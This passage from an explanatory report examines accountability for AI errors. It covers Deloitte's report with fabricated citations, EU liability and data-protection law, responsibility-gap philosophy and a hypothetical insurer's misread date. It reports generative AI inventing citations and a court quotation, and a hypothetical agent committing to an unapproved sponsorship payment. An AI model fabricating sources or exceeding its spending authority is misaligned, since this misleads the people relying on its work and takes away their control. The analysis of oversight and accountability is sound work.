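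The report cited academic works that did not exist and, according to Fortune (2025), contained an invented quotation from a federal court judgment. Chris Rudge, a researcher at Sydney University, noticed the errors and alerted the media. A journalist also pointed out, in an enquiry included in the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Documents released under FOI*, that the report cited a genuine article under the wrong title. According to the journalist, the report used the article to justify software design principles such as modularity, but the article argues against "excessive restricted conditionality".

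The department had agreed that Deloitte could use specified AI tools to analyse computer code. Deloitte staff had also used generative AI to summarise a legal case and to complete and format citations, and the firm later confirmed that this had probably contributed to the errors. In September 2025 the department demanded that Deloitte repay the final instalment of A$97,587.11. It argued that the payment depended on a report of professional quality, and noted that Deloitte had not followed its own policy on telling clients about AI.

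A department spokesperson confirmed the refund to CFO Dive. It was about 22 per cent of the contract's original value, but the payment schedule determined that figure, so it is a poor measure of how serious the errors were. No court ruled on the matter.

Deloitte corrected the references and maintained that its findings and recommendations were unaffected. That may be true, but a government department pays for an assurance report so that it can rely on conclusions it has not reached itself, and checking the references is one of the few ways it can test those conclusions. In its apology, Deloitte (2025) accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". The corrected report had to be corrected again in February 2026, according to the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025).

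### The company that supplies the software

None of these disputes reached the company whose model produced the text. In the European Union, the new Product Liability Directive, (EU) 2024/2853, will soon give people who suffer certain kinds of harm a clearer claim against such companies.

Manufacturers must compensate people for damage from defective products even if the manufacturer took reasonable care. The directive extends this rule to software, including AI systems that customers use over the internet, and treats the developer as the manufacturer. It exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. It also does not count information, such as the contents of an e-book, as a product. Courts may have to decide whether a model's wrong answer counts as software or as information.

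The directive applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Older products stay under the previous rules, which date from 1985. A model that its provider keeps updating could move from the old rules to the new ones, because an update can be a substantial modification, and a substantially modified product can count as a new one.

Member states have until the same date to put the directive into national law, which is what claimants will sue under. States generally can't offer more or less protection than the directive does, but they have some choice over the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. If a state misses the deadline, a claimant generally can't enforce the directive directly against a private company, but courts must interpret existing national law in line with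 it as far as possible.

#### Proving a defect in software

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. In judging this, courts consider how people can be expected to use the product and whether it can keep learning after release. A provider can't escape liability by showing that the defect arose after release if an update under the provider's control caused it.

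The claimant has to prove the defect, the damage and the connection between them. With a language model, the provider would hold much of the evidence. Suppose a hospital's software recommends ten times the right dose and injures a patient. Once she has presented enough to make her claim plausible, a court can order the provider to disclose relevant evidence, while protecting trade secrets.

The court must presume that the product was defective if the provider doesn't comply, or if the claimant shows an obvious malfunction or a breach of mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm.

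Even after disclosure, the injured person may find the case too technical to prove. If proving it is excessively difficult and she shows that a defect is likely, that it probably caused her injury, or both, the court must presume what she has shown to be likely. The provider can rebut any of these presumptions with evidence.

#### Why a refused claim may fall outside

The directive helps only people who have suffered the kinds of damage it lists.

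| What happens | Does it count as damage? |
|---|---|
| Software gives the wrong dose and injures a patient | Yes |
| A user suffers medically recognised psychological harm | Yes |
| A faulty update erases a family's photographs | Yes |
| A fault destroys a machine used only for business | No |
| An insurer wrongly refuses a valid claim | Probably not |

A thief took the hypothetical claimant's camera, and the software cost her only the money that the insurer should have paid. Lawyers call this pure economic loss. The directive's preamble lists it, along with discrimination and breaches of privacy, as an example of harm that should not by itself make a manufacturer liable. A misread date is also hard to classify as a defect, because the directive defines defects in terms of safety.

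The insurer can't use the directive to recover its own costs from the provider either, since only individuals can claim. It would have to rely on its contract. The European Commission had proposed a separate directive to make fault easier to prove in cases involving AI. That directive might have helped some people with purely financial losses, but in 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal.

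### Decisions that software prepares and a person confirms

The claimant might do better under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision made solely by automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A refused insurance claim would probably qualify. An organisation may still automate such decisions if a contract makes this necessary, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. Where it relies on the contract or on consent, the person can demand human intervention, give her side and contest the decision. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data such as medical details, which are common in travel claims.

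Everything then depends on the word "solely". If a handler signs each refusal, the insurer could say that a person made the decision.

In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice considered a related argument in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency (Case C-634/21). A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving information from SCHUFA, which calculates the probability that a person will repay. She asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. It explained the method only in outline, citing trade secrecy, and said that its customers made the actual decisions.

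The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that had referred the case, a low score almost always led to refusal. The judges were concerned that counting only the lender's refusal as a decision would leave a gap in protection. The agency would not have to explain a score that in practice determined the outcome, and the lender would not know how the agency had calculated it.

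The ruling makes it harder for an organisation to avoid Article 22 by placing a person at the end of an automated process. Data protection authorities had already advised in 2018 that human involvement must be more than a token gesture, and that the person must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

It is less clear how the ruling would apply to the claims desk. SCHUFA predicted someone's behaviour, whereas the insurer uses a model to copy a fact out of a letter and then applies a fixed rule to it. The handlers' approval rate wouldn't settle the matter, because it would be high whether or not they read the letters. A court would learn more from whether handlers could see the letters, how long they spent on them and what happened when they disagreed.

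The claimant has a simpler remedy under Article 16 of the GDPR, which lets people have inaccurate personal data corrected. The recorded date of her notice is data about her, and it is wrong. Correcting it wouldn't oblige the insurer to pay, but running the corrected date through the engine would produce a different decision. If she lost money because the insurer broke the GDPR, Article 82 also lets her claim compensation for that financial loss, which the Product Liability Directive probably doesn't.

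#### Oversight duties under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates human review more directly, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard its output and stop it. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also follow the provider's instructions and keep the system's logs for at least six months.

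These two articles come close to requiring what human review needs to work. A provider whose screen hides the claimant's letter would struggle to meet the first, and a manager who allows too little time to read the letter would struggle to meet the second. But neither article gives an injured person a right to compensation.

The duties for high-risk systems were originally due to start in August 2026, with a later date for AI in certain regulated products. National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law had entered into force and postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists individually, such as judging whether someone is creditworthy, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices.

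The claims desk would probably fall outside them even then. For insurance, the list covers assessing risks and setting prices for individuals in life and health policies, not deciding travel claims. The Act also makes an exception for systems that perform a narrow procedural task, and its preamble gives turning unstructured data into structured data as an example. Reading a date out of a letter seems to fit that example, although at the claims desk whether somebody gets paid depends on the date.

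### Sharing the loss between provider, deployer and reviewer

None of the rulings described here divides fault between a provider, a deployer and a reviewer. Air Canada was the only defendant in *Moffatt*. In *Ayinde* the judges apportioned blame only among the people involved. They cleared the paralegal, and in the second case they declined to refer a barrister who had reviewed the documents and advised against the application. He had not put the material before the court, and the judges thought it arguable whether he should have commented on the citations.

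Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D go further in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, a book published in preprint in October 2026. They write that no legal regime yet apportions responsibility along the whole chain, and that no court has ruled on an AI agent's act as such. The decisions above are consistent with this, but the claim is hard to establish for every country because companies settle many disputes privately and small-claims decisions often go unreported.

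Legislators have settled parts of the question in advance. California's statute lets a defendant argue that others share the fault. Article 82 of the GDPR lets an injured person recover the full amount from either a company or its supplier if both are responsible for the damage from the same processing. The one that pays can then reclaim the other's share. If the invented claimant lost £900 and a court considered the provider two-thirds responsible, she could collect all £900 from the insurer, which could then pursue the provider for £600.

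Under the Product Liability Directive, a manufacturer's liability to the injured person does not shrink because someone else's act or omission contributed to the damage. If a nurse reviewing the software's output misses the tenfold dose, the software's provider still owes the patient full compensation, though it may be able to recover part of that from the hospital under national law.

*Acting with AI* (2026) proposes a finer division of liability for agents that act on a user's behalf. In its invented example, a user tells an agent to arrange meetings and speaking opportunities at Davos, and the agent agrees to a five-figure sponsorship payment. Under the proposal, the user's liability depends on whether he controlled or knowingly approved that step. If the system lacked spending limits or a request for confirmation, the developer, the tool supplier or the deployer may be liable instead.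 A court would decide from the logs and from what the interface allowed the user to check. The proposal does not bind courts, but under it a reviewer's approval would count for less if the reviewer had no means of checking what they approved.

The handler would rarely have to pay a claimant, since employers are generally liable for mistakes their staff make at work. She could still lose her job over a letter she had no time to check. Employment law may give her some protection, but none of the AI rules described here would cover whether her dismissal was fair.

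## How accountability should be assigned

The hypothetical insurer could pay the wrongly refused claimant and still dismiss the handler who signed the letter. The laws on AI don't settle whether the dismissal would be fair. Some philosophers think nobody can fairly be held accountable for what an unpredictable machine does. Others would hold the person who signed, the organisation, or the model's supplier accountable.

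### Whether anyone can answer for an unpredictable machine

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, starts from the premise that people are responsible only for what they control, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose freely between alternatives. The manufacturer of an ordinary machine passes control to the operator through a manual that describes what the machine will do. The operator is responsible for the results if the machine behaves as described, and the manufacturer is responsible if it doesn't. For example, someone who burns down his house with a candle is responsible for the fire unless the candle exploded, in which case its maker is.

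A machine that keeps learning in use doesn't fit this scheme. Matthias imagines a lift system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day keeps an executive waiting for half an hour, so he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the system changed its own settings after it left the factory. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he thinks is unrealistic, or accept a "responsibility gap". *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) applies the argument to agents built on language models, whose actions neither the developer nor the user can predict, even though the user wrote the prompt.

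The insurer's model doesn't learn from the letters it reads, so it differs from the lift. But nobody could have predicted that it would misread this particular letter, and that is enough to raise the same problem.

*The Accountability Horizon* (2026) calls people who think the gap is impossible to close "fatalists" and those who think existing institutions can absorb it "deflationists". One reply to the fatalists is that somebody chose to use the machine. *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (2021) cites Champagne and Tonkens, who argue that supervisors and users should take responsibility for deploying such systems, particularly when the consequences are serious.

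The reply works well for the claims desk. The insurer could not foresee this particular misreading, but its tests could not rule out about 100 misreadings a month, and somebody still let the model's dates go to the rules engine without a second check. That person had the test results and could have required a check, so the decision meets Matthias's own condition for responsibility.

Matthias allows in a footnote that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling an adaptive lift without advertising its dangers, but adds that there may have been no safe alternative. In another footnote he rejects having an expert check every output, because nobody would need the machine if an expert were available. Neither point helps the insurer much. A handler could have checked the date against the claimant's own sentence in 20 seconds, and the model would still have saved most of the handler's reading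 time.

Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, develop the reply into what they call strict moral answerability, under which someone who sets an AI agent to work must answer for what it does, even if she is not at fault, because she could have taken precautions earlier. Their example is the head of a research group whose agent handles dozens of messages an hour. She can't review every message without losing the benefit of the agent, but she can set rules in advance, decide when the agent must refer a message to her, and inspect the logs afterwards.

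This ensures that someone answers for harm, but there may still be no one to blame. Suppose the insurer had tested its model on 3,000 letters without finding an error, and a careful handler had compared each date with the claimant's sentence, but a wrong date still got through. Perhaps nobody would deserve blame. Matthias writes that society collectively bears the loss when an accident is no one's fault. Here, the claimant would bear it alone unless the insurer explained the mistake and paid.

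*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) suggests a more radical approach, sanctioning the machine when nobody can identify a human owner to take responsibility. *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (2022) reports the objection that accountability requires properties such as consciousness, which existing systems lack. The proposal does not apply to the insurer, because it is clear who runs the claims desk.

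### The person who signs

On the professional view, whoever signs a document is responsible for all of it, as the English judges held in *Ayinde*. The injured person then knows who is responsible, and the signer has a strong reason to check the document. But this approach suits a barrister better than a handler, who has much less control over her work.

Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that the nearest person often takes the blame for a system they barely controlled. In a "moral crumple zone", a human operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver.

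One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. Two maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally stopped the flow of water that cooled the system. The reactor shut down as planned, but a relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. Backup pipes were useless because a worker had left valves closed after a test two days earlier, and nothing in the control room showed this. The operators had to infer the water level from an auxiliary tank that remained full, so they concluded there was too much water and switched off the emergency pumps. More than a third of the core melted.

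Newspapers reported human error. A presidential commission wrote that "except for human failures" the accident would have been a minor incident, although it also described systemic problems. Elish accepts that the operators' actions made the accident worse. But they were working from false information in the control room. Managers had known about the clogging for weeks without shutting down the reactor, and had directed workers to test valves in a way that cut corners. The emphasis on the operators drew attention away from these decisions.

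The handler was in a similar position, because everything else in the draft letter agreed with the wrong date. Elish's cases don't show how often such blame is unfair, and they don't excuse a reviewer who had a real chance to find the mistake and didn't take it.

#### An experiment on people with little choice

*Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) tested how people feel when software restricts what they can do. The 274 participants watched videos from a simulated delivery drone that ran into ten critical situations, such as bad weather. Each time, the screen showed six possible actions, and participants had up to seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. A simulated AI greyed out actions as unsafe, leaving different groups with six, four, two or one to choose from. In the last situation, every action led to a crash. Participants then rated their own responsibility, the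 AI's and its developer's on seven-point scales.

People with only one available action felt less responsible than those with two, four or six. They also felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash. Among the groups that had a choice, the number of options made no significant difference. Ratings of the developer did not differ significantly between any of the groups. The abstract reports the same for ratings of the AI, but the results section reports a significant difference between the one-action and six-action groups.

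In the last situation nobody could have saved the drone, yet people with two or more options felt more responsible than people with one. Their choices had mattered in the earlier rounds, which may have influenced them. But the result also suggests that appearing to have a choice can make people feel responsible, even if the choice makes no difference. A screen with "approve" and "reject" buttons could have the same effect on a handler who can't see the claimant's letter. Faas and colleagues warn designers against offering such "pseudo-choices".

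The restriction also improved decisions only when it left participants a single action. Those with two or four options did no better than those with all six. Faas and colleagues therefore question whether human oversight should be required where safety measures remove the overseer's responsibility and her involvement brings no real benefit. If a handler can only press "sign", her main role in the process is to take the blame when something goes wrong.

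The participants were not experts, and the crashes had no real consequences. Faas and colleagues measured what overseers felt, not how managers or courts would judge them, and did not ask about the overseer's employer. They note that overseers can be praised for preventing harm as well as blamed for causing it, but every participant judged a crash in the last round.

Another risk is that organisations could shift some blame onto their AI systems. *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* reports earlier findings that people hold AI systems responsible, though less responsible than humans. *The Accountability Horizon* cites a study by Noh in which lay people spread responsibility across a network of humans and machines. These findings describe opinions and don't establish who deserves blame, but they suggest that if an insurer told claimants "the system misread your letter", some might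 accept that explanation.

### The organisation that uses the model

On the enterprise view, the deployer is accountable whether or not anyone there was at fault. In ITPro's *Does Your AI Need a Psychologist?*, Donna Wilczek of the software company Basware says that accountability "follows ownership of the process, not proximity to the mistake". Daria Hvizdalova of Make, another software company, wants every important AI workflow to have a named owner who can change or suspend it.

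Most of the people ITPro quotes work for companies that sell business software, so they benefit if their customers accept accountability. Their argument is still sound for the claims desk. The insurer chose the model, decided what it could do and set the number of handlers, and it profits from the speed. It can also change any of those choices, which the claimant and the handler can't.

Hvizdalova also suggests that if people approve 99 per cent of an AI's proposals, their approval is probably a rubber stamp. But reviewers who made no mistakes would also approve 99 per cent if 1 per cent of the proposals were wrong. The enterprise view is stronger when it relies on who controls the process.

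An organisation that must pay regardless of fault may treat errors as a running cost and never investigate them. Strict moral answerability helps because the organisation also owes an explanation.

#### Whether larger penalties would help

*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) models whether human oversight would be easier to keep effective if firms selling AI-assisted expert work promised their clients larger payments for work that fails. The promise is part of the firm's contract with the client, and the firm pays, not its staff. A client can't tell from the finished work whether anyone at the firm could still catch the AI's mistakes, but a large promise would be expensive to keep for a firm where no one could.

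If a failure costs the client v and she can prove it with probability θ, the promised payment L has to satisfy

$$L \geq \frac{v}{\theta}$$

If she loses £900 and can prove the loss half the time, the firm would have to promise at least £1,800 for her to break even on average.

In his model, Bauer assumes that a court enforces the full multiple in such promises only if it recognises a legitimate interest in preserving human capability, and otherwise awards compensation for the loss. He also assumes that a court recognises this interest only where such promises would already let clients distinguish capable firms from others. Under these assumptions, English courts could settle into either enforcing large promises or awarding compensation alone, depending on what the market expected at the start.

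Bauer says he knows of no court that has recognised the interest. He calibrated the model's main values from legal sources and his own earlier work instead of estimating them from data. He discloses that he founded a compliance firm, and such firms may gain business when companies worry about oversight. The model is therefore not evidence that larger penalties improve oversight. It also doesn't cover employees, so it doesn't support fining handlers.

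The point about proof holds without Bauer's assumptions about courts. Suppose that each month the invented insurer wrongly refuses 50 claims worth £900 each, and only ten of those claimants complain and win. It pays them £9,000 and keeps the £36,000 it owes the others. If it only has to pay people who complain, it has little financial reason to fix the problem, so it should also have to search its records for the other 40.

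### Control before anything goes wrong

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) responds to the debate on autonomous weapons but also considers civilian systems such as self-driving cars. It sets two conditions for human control, tracking and tracing.

The tracking condition requires a system's behaviour to respond to the relevant reasons of the relevant people. As Baum and colleagues explain, a system tracks a reason if changing the reason would change its behaviour. The insurer can test this by changing "I rang you on the 12th" to "I rang you on the 13th". If the model still returns the 21st, it isn't tracking the date of notice.

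Later work by Mecacci and Santoni de Sio distinguishes reasons close to an action from more distant ones, such as plans and values. A self-driving car may brake and merge well but fail to follow its driver's plan to get home safely rather than quickly. Similarly, the rules engine responds correctly to the date it receives, but not to the fact that a claimant reported late because she was unconscious in hospital.

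Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition requires that people can always trace an outcome back to at least one human in the chain of design and operation. According to Baum and colleagues, that person must understand what the system can do and be in a suitable position to take moral responsibility for it. The claims desk would fail this condition if the manager and the handlers believed that the model looked dates up, while the provider's engineers knew how it worked but not that anyone was using it to refuse claims.

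An insurer can check both conditions before it sends any letters, so they are useful for deciding whether to deploy a model. They are less useful for dividing accountability afterwards, because "at least one human" could be the manager, which would leave open what the handler should be accountable for.

### What providers should answer for

Some scholars would put more responsibility on the companies that build AI systems, because the systems are those companies' tools. A provider can correct a fault for all its customers at once, and it holds evidence that a deployer can't produce, such as records of how it trained and tested the model. But the provider doesn't set the insurer's deadlines or staffing, and it may have no experience with travel claims.

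*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) helps to separate the two roles. It proves that, if a model can produce any text, a filter that blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one exists only when some procedure can always decide whether a text is forbidden. Some rules have no such procedure, so no engineering can produce a perfect filter for them. Perfect checks remain possible for some rules, and the proof does not show how often errors occur.

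Amer and colleagues conclude that neither a model's provider nor the company deploying it should promise general perfection or use its impossibility as an excuse. The provider should therefore answer for its claims about the model, for faults it knew about or should have found, and for changes it makes. The deployer should answer for relying on the model in a particular job.

### A framework for finding what is missing

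Chaturvedi and colleagues organise the subject into four layers: where the model came from, how an application uses it, how people review it, and how the organisation governs it and puts mistakes right. For each party, they name the records others can use to hold it to account, such as a provider's evaluation reports or a professional's review records. They also divide accountability into five dimensions, which the last column below applies to the invented desk.

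| Dimension | Question | Sign of failure at the claims desk |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure and justification | Can people explain and justify their decisions? | Nobody can say why dates had no second check |
| Oversight | Can people meaningfully review and override? | Handlers sign without seeing the letters |
| Organisation | Are roles and reporting routes in place? | A handler who notices a pattern has nobody to tell |
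| Moral and professional duty | Do people keep their duty of care? | Staff say that the system made the decision |
| Enforcement and redress | Does someone investigate failures and put them right? | The insurer pays one claimant and looks for no others |

An organisation can do well on one or two dimensions and still be unaccountable overall. Chaturvedi and colleagues found that the studies they reviewed cover enforcement and redress least often. They describe the framework as an unvalidated synthesis of existing work. It is a useful checklist for finding gaps, but it doesn't determine how much a particular handler should answer for.

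### Authority, information and time

These arguments support a working test in which a person answers for a step to the extent that she had the authority to change it, the information to judge it and the time to do so. The organisation answers for the outcome, and for whether its people had that authority, information and time.

The need for authority and information comes from Matthias's condition of control, which also underlies Elish's defence of the Three Mile Island operators. Time matters because a handler can't use a letter she has no time to read. The organisation's accountability comes from the reply to Matthias. Because the organisation chose to deploy the system and could have taken precautions, it must answer even when none of its staff is to blame.

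Amer and colleagues similarly write that institutions must give accountable people the "information, time, and authority" to challenge outcomes, revise policies or suspend use. This requirement can also limit what an institution may blame on an employee.

A person who fails to meet any one of the three conditions has little to answer for at that step, however fully she meets the other two. For example, someone with full authority and the letter in front of her can't answer for a five-minute check if she has only 30 seconds to do it.

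A person's information has to include whatever she could reasonably have found out with the authority and time she had. Otherwise the test would reward a manager for never asking about error rates. People with more authority are therefore expected to find out more, as the manager can order a test of 3,000 letters and a handler can't.

Investigators may still disagree about what was reasonable. They can use the test to identify which facts to establish, but not to calculate each person's exact share of accountability.

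### The wrong date, person by person

Suppose that in the invented case the handler could open the claimant's letter and correct the date, no warning appeared, and the provider had not changed the model since the insurer tested it. The workflow owner is the manager who designed the process and set the number of handlers.

| Party | Answers for | To whom | On what evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | The accuracy of its claims about the model; known faults; notice of changes | The insurer; regulators where the law provides | Evaluation reports, version history, notices to customers |
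| Workflow owner | Sending unchecked dates to the engine; testing; staffing | The insurer's senior management | Test results, workload figures, catch rates, warnings received |
| Rules author | Whether the engine's rule matches the policy | The workflow owner; internal auditors | The policy, the rule's history, the 32 test cases |
| Handler | Reasonable use of the time she had; reporting problems she noticed | Her manager, with a right to see the evidence | What her screen showed, time spent, changes and reports made |
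| Insurer | The refusal, and whether its staff could do their jobs | The claimant, the ombudsman and the courts | The complete record, and what it did for others affected |

The workflow owner has more to explain than any other individual. She had the authority to add a check, could have learned the likely error rate, and had as much time as she needed before the launch. The rules author has little to explain because the rule was right, but would have more to explain if the engine had used 20 days where the policy allowed 30.

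The handler's accountability is less clear. She had 4.5 minutes for each claim, and reading a letter and noting its date takes five minutes. If the five handlers had done nothing else, they could have checked about 9,000 of the 10,000 letters, so missing one wrong date doesn't show that she was careless. A log showing that she had opened no letters all week would be a reason to question her, unless her manager had told her to work that way.

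The claimant needs none of this to get an answer, because the insurer owes her one whichever of its employees made the mistake.

### How the allocation changes with the facts

| Change in the facts | Answers for more | Answers for less |
|---|---|---|
| Handlers get 30 seconds a claim | Workflow owner | Handler |
| The handler dismisses a clear warning | Handler | Workflow owner |
| The workflow owner ignores a handler's warning | Workflow owner | Handler |
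| The provider changes the model without notice | Provider | Workflow owner, if she tests regularly |

The handler can't read the letter in the 30 seconds she has for each claim. She still answers for mistakes she could see in the draft, such as a stranger's name, but the workflow owner answers for the pace. If senior managers refused her request for more staff, they answer for that refusal.

The same 30 seconds could be enough if the software showed the date beside the claimant's sentence and the check took 20 seconds. A handler who then approved "21st" next to "I rang you on the 12th" would have had the authority, information and time to stop the mistake. A better screen therefore reduces the insurer's errors but also makes the handler more accountable for those she approves, which is fair as long as the software shows her the right sentence.

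Next, suppose the screen shows a warning that the letter contains two dates, and the handler has time to check but dismisses it. She is accountable for dismissing it, and the workflow owner can show that the safeguard worked. The handler would be less accountable if the screen showed so many false warnings that she could not check them all.

A handler can also warn the workflow owner. Suppose she reports that the model confuses the date of a call with the date of a flight, and nothing changes for a month. She has used the only authority she has. The owner now has the information as well as the authority and time to act on it, so the owner is accountable for each similar error that follows. The managers at Three Mile Island who knew about the clogged pipe were in much the same position.

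In the last case, the provider replaces the model without telling anyone, and the new version misreads more dates. The insurer's earlier tests no longer apply. The provider is accountable to the insurer for not announcing the change. The workflow owner is accountable only for whether she had set up another way to detect changes, such as repeating the 300-letter test every week. If the provider had announced the update and she had not tested it, she would bear most of the accountability.

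The insurer owes the claimant the same duty in all these cases. It can try to recover money from the provider, but blaming the provider for changing the model doesn't correct her claim.

### Whether everyone could escape

One objection to naming five parties is that each can blame the other four. The provider can blame how the insurer used its model, the workflow owner can blame the budget, and the handler can blame a lack of time.

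Group decisions make this worse. Suppose three managers are deciding whether to launch the model, and all agree that it needs accurate reading, enough handlers and good records. One doubts the accuracy, another the staffing and the third the records, so each would vote against the launch. But if they vote on each requirement separately, all three requirements pass two to one and the launch goes ahead, even though every manager can truthfully say afterwards that they thought it unwise.

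*Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025) describes the same problem for a panel choosing between job candidates. It also reports a result by Braham and van Hees that, in such a setting, a procedure must let one person determine the decision if it is to avoid both gaps in responsibility and what they call its "fragmentation". Although the result covers only a particular kind of vote, it supports the case for a single workflow owner who can refuse a launch. The other managers could still advise her, and the record would show whether she followed their advice.

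The objection also treats accountability as a fixed amount, so that each additional party leaves less for the others. A court may divide a £900 debt between two companies in this way, but the provider and the workflow owner each have to explain their own decisions. If the provider explains why it changed the model without notice, the workflow owner still has to explain why nobody repeated the test.

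The drone experiment suggests that organisations should make these assignments in advance. When participants had only one action available, they felt less responsible, but they did not rate the developer as more responsible. People may not automatically shift responsibility to whoever removed the overseer's choice. At the claims desk, a written assignment would have to name the workflow owner before the first letter goes out and give the handler access to the log in case someone later blames her.

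None of this helps the claimant if nobody can make the insurer answer for its decisions. For example, the insurer might refuse to release its records, or the ombudsman might have no power to order a search for other wrongly refused claims. The insurer could then have a named person responsible for every step and still leave those claims unpaid.
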